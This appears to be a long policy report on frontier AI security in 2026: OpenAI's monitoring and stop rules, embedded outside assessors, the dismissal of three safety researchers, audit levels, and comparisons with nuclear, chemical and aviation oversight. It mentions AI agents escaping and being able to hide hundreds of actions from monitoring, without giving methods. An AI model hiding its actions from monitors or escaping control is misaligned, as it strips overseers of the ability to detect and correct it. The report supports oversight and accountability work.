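The last row comes from OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the safeguards a model needs and has a board committee oversee decisions about them. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but did not say who those people would be. The rules for restarting matter at least as much as the rules for stopping, because in July staff repaired the service without understanding what the agents had been doing, and testing then resumed.

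The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It works only as long as staff can tolerate the false alarms. If monitoring raised 40 false alarms a month and staff cleared 95% of them in time, they would still stop two harmless runs a month, each of which may tie up thousands of expensive chips. A company tired of these stops could make the monitor less sensitive without changing the published rule.

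If Control Room breaks down, or an intruder disables it, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it works again. By November this applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest. Halting a training run this way mostly costs money, whereas locking the pump room door at a nuclear plant could keep an operator from preventing an accident. A shutdown could become more dangerous if models come to do most of OpenAI's security work, as the company expects, because it might block those models too.

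OpenAI also wants evidence of safety before a training run starts or continues. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says every frontier reinforcement learning run should need structured safety documentation before it continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability and are hard to predict. By November, any job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety justification in Control Room.

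This resembles the American rule that nuclear plants must check a change for conflicts before they make it. However, nuclear plants have to satisfy a regulator, while OpenAI set its requirement for itself. The requirement also depends on reviewers reading each justification carefully, because someone who approves 50 in an afternoon gives about as much protection as a colleague who approves access to the weights without looking.

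### Moving engineers to security

In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' anonymous sources. Two sources said he had recently taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. TechRadar instead reports that OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses.

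If both descriptions are of the same effort, they differ on how much work it involved. With 400 engineers, a quarter working full time for a month would be 100 engineer-months of work, while a quarter working one day a week would be 20 over the same month. A short burst of work suits a backlog of known faults, but access lists and logs need attention every week. It isn't clear from either description who does that once the engineers go back to building products.

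Anthropic announced its own changes in a post on 31 August. It paused some evaluations and training environments and reassigned about 150 engineers. It later delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that it had decided this independently of any security incident. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down in general than that it was responding to the year's break-ins.

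### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have examined the Hugging Face incident more closely than any of the new controls. The victim published its own account, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the agents had done. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigated the agents' behaviour and published a separate report. The 20% extra computing power that OpenAI says monitoring needs, the 35-second stop and the independence of the new barriers are so far the company's own claims.

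On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
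| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

METR's work comes closest to checking the conditions that OpenAI set in August. None of the four is mainly meant to find out whether a thief or a dishonest employee could take the weights. Cathedral's team might find a way to do this, but OpenAI hired it to help improve its defences, and the announcement includes no promise of a public verdict.

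Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

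Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. Her remarks appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to expand the arrangement.

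The restriction on Slack is easier to defend than the one on conversations. Intruders at OpenAI in 2023 and at Anthropic in October both targeted internal messages, and every extra account with access gives intruders another way in. OpenAI could let assessors search the messages on its premises, on a machine with no outside connection. The restriction on conversations limits assessors to approved lists of people, and an employee with bad news may not want to ask permission to share it, particularly after the dismissal of three safety researchers in October. An assessor might have learned of the missed warning of late May in an informal conversation.

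### Whether speed still wins

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some employees who had raised concerns at OpenAI before ChatGPT formed a similar impression of its management. In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said showed a loss of control.

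OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company slowed Astra, withdrew an internal model that its researchers valued, and twice stopped important training. The two stops covered different work and lasted 25 days in total. The extra monitoring is an ongoing expense. At 20% overhead, a workload that needs 10,000 chips to generate its models' output needs the equivalent of another 2,000 for monitoring.

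These sacrifices count against a strong version of DePue's claim, in which speed always wins. He had also left before the pauses and did not see from the inside how the company decided on them. But both pauses followed an escape. OpenAI did not halt the tests after what its staff saw in late May, although stopping then would have meant giving up far less than it did in August. Astra is better evidence in the company's favor, because a test result was enough to slow the work before anyone was harmed. Even so, that decision came less than three weeks after OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, when officials and the press were watching closely.

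A more convincing sign would be a developer holding back a large training run because the safety documentation is weak, when no incident is in the news. Outsiders would rarely hear about such a decision, so the assessors' reports may be the best place to find one.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since argued for common standards, partly because of competition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. Otherwise, they argue, a careful company accepts the disadvantages of caution without knowing whether its rivals are doing the same. Altman and Brockman thus accept much of DePue's premise, even if OpenAI rejects his conclusion.

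The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

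## October 2026: when confidentiality rules collide with safety work

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni says he worked on that inquiry too.

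The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used the messaging app Signal to exchange self-deleting messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

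Greenblatt was an outsider, but the researchers' work involved some contact with him. METR had hired him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak also wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He also says he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the researchers told Greenblatt and how they sent it.

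### What each side says

OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a note on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three fired researchers had published. The note also says that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (full text in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

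The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

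Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what information the company thinks the three mishandled, or whether any of it reached a journalist or a competitor. According to Korbak, many people in Silicon Valley set their messages to delete automatically as a basic precaution, so the deleted messages are weaker evidence than they may look. Suppose an investigator starts with a 5% suspicion of an employee, and 90% of leakers use automatic deletion. If 60% of innocent employees also use it, finding it on the employee's phone raises the suspicion to only about 7%. If just 5% of innocent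 employees use it, the suspicion rises to about 49%. Automatic deletion protects conversations if the phone is stolen, but it also destroys messages that could clear the employee.

OpenAI may have better evidence and good legal reasons not to publish it. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, acknowledges this possibility but notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of earlier disputes such as Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Their belief reflects OpenAI's reputation more than the facts of this case, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right.

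Even a justified dismissal can silence colleagues if they can't tell which rule it enforced. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is an interested party reporting private conversations, but his claim is plausible, since nobody has publicly told staff what the three did that others should avoid.

Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but that has not happened. METR was one of the four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November.

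### Bayer and the barge dock

An older case shows more clearly how a company can use a security rule to delay safety work, because its chief executive later described the motive. On 28 August 2008 an explosion at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers. The plant also handled methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, planned to present its preliminary findings at a public meeting on 19 March 2009.

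Bayer invoked the Maritime Transportation Security Act, a 2002 law that protects ports against terrorism. The plant had a barge dock, and Bayer argued that the law therefore covered its whole 400-acre site. No company had tried to limit the Board's disclosures this way in the Board's 11 years of operation, according to a press report reprinted by the First Amendment Coalition. ISHN's *CSB chairman cites process safety problems in August, 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion* reports that Bayer marked about 2,000 pages as sensitive security information. The Board then cancelled its meeting so that it could examine the claim (Federation of American Scientists, *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*). Its chairman, John Bresland, said the issue had "basically" halted the investigation for ten weeks, according to Tom Breen of the Associated Press.

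Bayer had early reason to doubt how much the law covered. In January 2009, after a meeting about the Board's requests, a Bayer employee emailed Kevin Kiefer, a Coast Guard commander. The employee acknowledged that Kiefer could not confirm that information about the plant's processes and inventory was security sensitive, although the Coast Guard did consider the site security plan security sensitive.

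In April William Buckner, Bayer CropScience's chief executive, told a congressional committee that the company had invoked the law partly out of "a desire to limit negative publicity". He also acknowledged that some managers had first thought the law let them withhold information about methyl isocyanate from the Board (Chemical Facility Security News, 2009). In *Failure to Communicate*, Dorsey, an official responsible for emergencies in West Virginia, saw the claim as an attempt to stifle the Board's report.

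The Coast Guard, which administers the law, reviewed the Board's planned presentation and sent the Board its conclusions in a letter discussed in Chemical Facility Security News' *More Information on the Bayer CropScience Controversy* (2009). The two agencies agreed on what the Board could release, and the public meeting went ahead on 23 April. Bayer still maintained that the 2,000 pages were sensitive. That summer Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a bill to stop chemical companies from using security claims to hide carelessness, according to SEJ's *Rockefeller Introduces Bill To Outlaw Bayer Chem-Secrecy Ruse* (2009).

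Bayer's claim was plausible enough to delay a federal agency because a terrorist could use a list of where a plant keeps a toxic gas. Neighbours and emergency services needed some of the same information to judge their own danger. OpenAI faced a similar overlap, since a design that hides a model's reasoning is both a trade secret and a safety problem.

The comparison fails on motive, however, because Buckner admitted his company's motive, while OpenAI denies the one its former employees allege. No public document or testimony has so far contradicted that denial. The information at stake also differs. Competitors and foreign states are eager to know how Astra works, and in the same month prosecutors accused another OpenAI employee of hiding a recorder in a conference room.

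The biggest difference is that Bayer relied on a public law, so the Coast Guard could rule on what it covered, whereas OpenAI relied on its own policy, investigated the alleged breach itself and chose the penalty. METR was at OpenAI by invitation and had none of the legal powers of a federal investigator.

### Outsiders on the premises

One way to reduce such conflicts is to let outsiders see the secrets under controlled conditions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what they would need. At a minimum, auditors should be able to query the model freely. Stronger conclusions may require access to its weights, to versions without safeguards, and to incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and staff. The paper grades audits by how much a reader can rely on them:

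| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

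Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They want AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers, and they think the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

To protect secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices on devices that the company issues and monitors. The paper also borrows the "clean team" from company mergers, a group whose members may read confidential material but stay out of decisions where knowing it would give them a conflict of interest. Each auditor could see only part of the operation. Contracts would make auditors liable for leaks, and a profession could bar members who break the rules. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it.

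The method works at least on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Staff accompanied the two researchers, whose OpenAI devices never left the building. The researchers still found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

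Six METR employees now have much broader access at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and internal tools (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, except for model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak.

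That exclusion would have covered the most contested subject at OpenAI. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to read, assessors who know nothing about the architecture may notice the problem late or misjudge its cause. A clean team of two assessors could study the design on site and publish only whether people can still follow the model's reasoning and how the team tested this. Two people are easier to vet than a whole organisation, though either could still be an insider threat. METR has since hired Greenblatt from Redwood, which shows how small the field is and why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

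On-site assessors also have only as much access as the developer gives them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see where the assessors' access was limited.

### Who signs the redactions

The next problem is what the assessors may say afterwards. The terms agreed in 2026 vary:

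| Assessment | Who may remove material | What the assessor may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | OpenAI | Could not disclose redactions on its own |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, in limited categories | What kind of material is missing, and whether the removal was justified |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI may request removals | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

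METR's right to comment on Anthropic's removals, described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, soon proved useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying the aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

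Readers of that report know they are relying on METR's judgement, and they know roughly how much they can't check. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, they would not have known this. But a full list of redactions doesn't show that each one was necessary, and Anthropic owns the secrets and has an interest in how the report reads.

It would help if the developer put one named person in charge of redactions, who would sign each removal and give the reason, such as customer privacy, a weakness still open to attack, or a trade secret. Having to write "trade secret" repeatedly may lead the reviewer to question some of those removals. Disputed passages should go to a reviewer who doesn't work for the developer, just as the Coast Guard officials did not work for Bayer. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The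 committee is described as independent, but it is still part of OpenAI's own structure, and no agency plays the Coast Guard's role for AI.

### Rules that staff can follow

In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz considers clear rules an early test of OpenAI's response. OpenAI says the three broke policies that were already clear. If they were, it could publish them without revealing anything about the case.

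METR's confidentiality policy is a useful example because it has to protect several developers' secrets at once. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted to a single project, and labels channels and documents with their level. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by a codename, such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions. The policy also warns against easy, honest mistakes, such as putting a secret in the title of a calendar event or confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model. Such denials let a listener work out by elimination which models METR does have.

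METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews them afterwards. It encourages staff to flag possible lapses and praises those who handle secrets carefully. This applies a safety culture's reporting habits to confidentiality. It depends on people believing that an honest report won't get them fired, so Wang's claim that she reported her own mistake matters. If her account is right and complete, the next employee who opens the wrong email probably won't report it.

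A page of rules might be enough to govern contact with auditors. It would list the people staff may talk to, the topics they must leave out, the approved channels, and how long to keep messages. A channel that kept messages for a year on the company's servers would have prevented the argument about Signal. It would also give the company a record of everything staff tell auditors, so staff would need a separate channel for complaints about management. Clear rules would not stop someone who intends to leak, but they would make it easier to distinguish that person from a colleague who chose the wrong app.

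The two companies also have different defaults. Anthropic's staff may share anything with METR that isn't on a list of exceptions. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI's default protects secrets better when an employee is careless, but it discourages worried employees from coming forward.

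### What the law protects

California has the most specific protection for people in this position. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a danger, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

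They may report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so the act probably doesn't protect anything Korbak and Balesni told Greenblatt or METR.

It might protect what they told their superiors. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. If he could show that protected warnings contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, for legitimate reasons. He would have difficulty showing that hard-to-read reasoning is a specific and substantial danger, since it mainly makes other dangers harder to detect.

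The act also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. Anonymity is limited in practice, because if only four people know about a fault, their manager can often guess who reported it.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection again does not cover disclosures to a private evaluator. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was written to cover reports of dangers to the public and reports of security lapses that could let somebody steal AI technology. In the European Union, the general whistleblower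 directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Evaluators could fill part of the gap through their contracts with developers. An assessor who works on site under a confidentiality agreement is much safer to tell than a journalist. A developer could promise not to punish anyone for speaking to its assessors on the premises, and let the assessors protect the employee's name. The assessors could then take what they learned to the board's safety committee, which Transluce can already approach directly. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels for employees to find out whether a company has hidden something from its auditors. Assessors can't detect this well if they must tell the company before listening to an employee.

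### Two versions of the same report

The last remedy is to write two versions of each incident report. Brundage and colleagues recommend full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. In OpenAI's summer pilot, for example, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. Outsiders learned from the summary that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, but not how they could have done it.

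This split is easy to make when the dangerous part is a technical detail. The public needs to know what could have happened, how long the weakness existed, whether anyone used it and whether it has been fixed, but only the people who repair the system need the exact commands. The split is much harder to make when the finding itself is sensitive. At Bayer, the neighbours most needed to know how much poisonous gas the plant kept and how close the gas was to the explosion, and an attacker would have wanted to know the same.

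Two versions also leave out other developers, who need more detail than the public does. If a competitor's monitor has the same weakness, "an exploit could hide actions" gives its engineers almost nothing to look for. The developer could send them a third version with enough detail to test their own systems, and publish more once they have had time to fix the weakness. Software companies already handle many ordinary security flaws this way.

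Someone who has read the full report also has to confirm that the short one represents it accurately. Otherwise a company could describe a serious failure mildly and leave the evidence in the confidential version. The assessors are the obvious people to confirm this, but they need access both before and after the company makes fixes. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness from the summer pilot that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

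## What the law requires and what operators can see, sector by sector, at the end of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic use contracts to set what their assessors may see and publish, because no law specifies it. Government inspectors oversee nuclear plants and airlines, and oversaw high-risk chemical sites in the United States until 2023. The table compares the four sectors at the end of 2026. Its nuclear and chemical columns describe the United States, except for the incidents in the last row.

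| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the attacker | The regulator | Each company | Governments | Each developer |
| What is mandatory | Defence against the design basis threat | No federal anti-terrorism standards since July 2023 | Screening, staff checks, secure cockpits | "Adequate" protection in the EU; a published security policy in California |
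| Who inspects or tests | The regulator, though plants will soon lead the mock attacks | The company, or verifiers it hires | Government inspectors and undercover testers | The European Commission, if it chooses; assessors the developer invites |
| Who supplies intelligence | Federal agencies | A federal agency with a quarter of its former chemical staff | Governments, which can turn it into orders | Occasional government briefings; other developers |
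| Attacks publicly known | Isolated cases, such as Doel | 369 incidents in a review of the process industry | Many, because most are hard to hide | Several break-ins, but no confirmed theft of weights |

### The attacker a nuclear plant has to beat

Design basis threats have been part of US nuclear rules since 1979, according to the NRC, which revises them when it thinks the threat has changed. One covers sabotage that could release radioactivity, and the other covers theft of nuclear material. The public text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, opens with "a determined violent external assault, attack by stealth, or deceptive actions" and also covers insiders, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. A plant's security managers know how many attackers they must be able to defend against and the details of the attackers' weapons, but the public doesn't, because that information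 is in restricted documents.

A separate regulation exempts the plant's owner from having to protect it against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. No rule gives AI developers a similar exemption for attacks by the states at the top of RAND's scale.

A state can also describe the wrong attacker. Lyman (2026) recalls in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the main worries before September 2001 were vehicle bombs and heavily armed groups on the ground. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has criticised the NRC for more than two decades. He writes that even after 2001 the NRC never required plants to defend against jets or drones. He also thinks there is no practical protection against a hijacked airliner. If so, the design basis threat partly reflects what plants can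 defend against, and not only what attackers might do.

### Who runs the mock attack

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to melt the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC has run such exercises since 1991. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested (47%) had failed, although the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. According to Lyman, the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so that summer. David Orrik, who led the test team, objected internally, and other staff supported him. After the dissenters went to the press, the NRC had to bring the tests back.

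The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was about to let nuclear plants run their own security exercises when the 2001 attacks changed the politics. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to test each plant every three years. According to Lyman, about 5–10% of the plants tested each year since then have failed. With roughly 55 sites, that is one or two failures a year.

On 3 April 2026 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to hand force-on-force security exercises over to nuclear plants. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will phase out its own drills by 2028 and then observe one that the plant conducts. The agency will still choose the target inside the plant, but the plant will help plan the exercise, including some of the ways the mock attackers break in. NRC staff had recommended two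 exercises, with an option to give plants a larger part in writing the scenario.

The NRC will also stop labelling the results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". Jeremy Groom, acting director of its reactor office, says the scenarios will be more realistic because plants know their own buildings best. He also says both sides will learn more when neither is trying to win. People who build safety cultures make a similar argument about blame, and they have a point, since a plant that fears a bad mark has a reason to train for the test. But a pass or fail result is one of the few facts about a plant's security that officials can give outsiders without helping an attacker.

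The plant's part in the planning is more worrying. In the earlier example of the building with ten routes, the owner would be helping to choose the mock intruder's route. This matters even if the owner is honest, because owners would normally have repaired any weak route they knew of, and they will tend to suggest routes they have already thought about. Orrik called the industry's earlier plan for self-testing a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" of whatever the industry could afford. That is too harsh for the 2026 version, because the NRC keeps control of the target.

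The NRC is also cutting back routine inspections. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the new approach keeps the same goals while using about half the resources. Nuclear News reports 287 inspection hours a year before the change and 149 to 170 after it. The NRC is retiring eight of its 11 security inspection procedures and moving their most important parts into two new ones. Cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* found that the guidance for those inspections lacked clarity. That is a weak reason to inspect less often, though it does justify rewriting the guidance.

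The security rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would also change what counts as a successful attack. The NRC quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the existing regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Under the proposed rule, as Lyman reads it, an attack that caused a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island would no longer count as radiological sabotage if the expected radiation dose to the public stayed within the NRC's limits. A regulator concerned with public health could defend that definition, but it would let a plant meet the standard even if its guards failed to stop the attackers.

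### Chemical sites without inspectors

*Chemical Security*, a report published on 8 September 2026 by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the federal programme for chemical sites, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the programme in 2007 and started its assessments from what a site held rather than who might attack it. As of 2023, the programme classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical sites as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they kept, and sorted those sites into four tiers.

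Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, on subjects such as fences, access, staff checks and cybersecurity. Each standard stated a result and left the method to the company. Inspectors from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, were supposed to visit every two years and could order a site to correct its faults.

The programme started poorly. At a hearing covered by The Washington Times (2012), a congressman told the homeland security secretary that by the end of 2011 her staff had not approved any of more than 4,000 plans. For about four years, then, companies had to write plans by law without being told whether they were good enough. Later inspections did find faults, including unmonitored intrusion alarms and incomplete background checks.

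The law behind CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left for the summer (Axios, 2023). CISA can no longer make a site report its chemicals, admit an inspector or follow its own security plan, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*. Congress has not restored the programme, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. American Chemistry Council members still have the association's code, and waterfront sites still come under port security law.

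The companies most miss being able to check people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies can't see. CFATS required these checks for staff and unescorted visitors. The programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or roughly one in 38,000.

Whether the checks were worth the trouble depends on what the 13 people matched to the watchlist would have done, which nobody knows. Being on the watchlist isn't proof of a plot, but the checks may also have discouraged people who never applied. They were at least cheap for the government. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on them for some eight years, or about $8 for each person vetted and $300,000 for each match, not counting the companies' own costs. A successful attack on a large store of toxic gas would cost far more than the $4 million CISA spent, so the programme would have paid for itself even with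 a small chance of preventing one.

GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the checks on a voluntary basis, but DHS disagreed. GAO accepts that a voluntary scheme would raise legal and practical problems, because CISA doesn't know how many of the 45,000 sites would join or how it would protect the personal data.

Nobody has measured whether chemical sites became less secure after 2023. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed this, and GAO could not use the old inspection data in their current form. The industry council, three associations and six companies that GAO interviewed all named the loss of vetting as the biggest problem, but GAO did not choose them to be representative. They also had a financial interest, because the government had paid for the checks. Their answers are still some evidence of a problem, because companies don't often tell auditors that losing a regulation has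 hurt them.

### Governments that give airlines orders

In aviation, governments do much of the security work themselves or direct it closely. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers, checks their names against the watchlist, and can issue orders without the usual public consultation that airlines must follow at once. The European Union has common rules for airports and airlines, and the European Commission sends its own inspectors to check that national authorities enforce them. Since February 2026, the Part-IS rules have also required airlines in the EU to manage information security risks to flight safety.

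In August 2006, British police arrested a group planning to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. Within hours, Britain and the United States had banned most liquids from cabins. No airline could have discovered the plot from its own records, but because the governments ordered the ban directly, airlines didn't have to decide whether the threat was real.

Government control doesn't guarantee good results, though. In 2015 ABC News reported leaked test results showing that undercover investigators got banned items past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

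### What AI law says about security

Most of what developers do to manage AI risks is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some of these practices legal requirements.

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest security duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones, must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models itself.

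The Act doesn't define "adequate". The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply, much as the NRC's guidance does for nuclear plants. A developer that signs the chapter must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, and account for the model's current and likely future capabilities. The developer therefore writes its own design basis threat, which the Commission can question.

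The Code also requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities within five days of learning about it, including any in which someone copies the weights or the model copies itself out. It exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. That makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing one. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act.

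California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The act sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by following a modest policy but breaks the law if it promises more than it delivers. This gives companies a reason to write cautiously, although customers and the press can at least compare the published frameworks.

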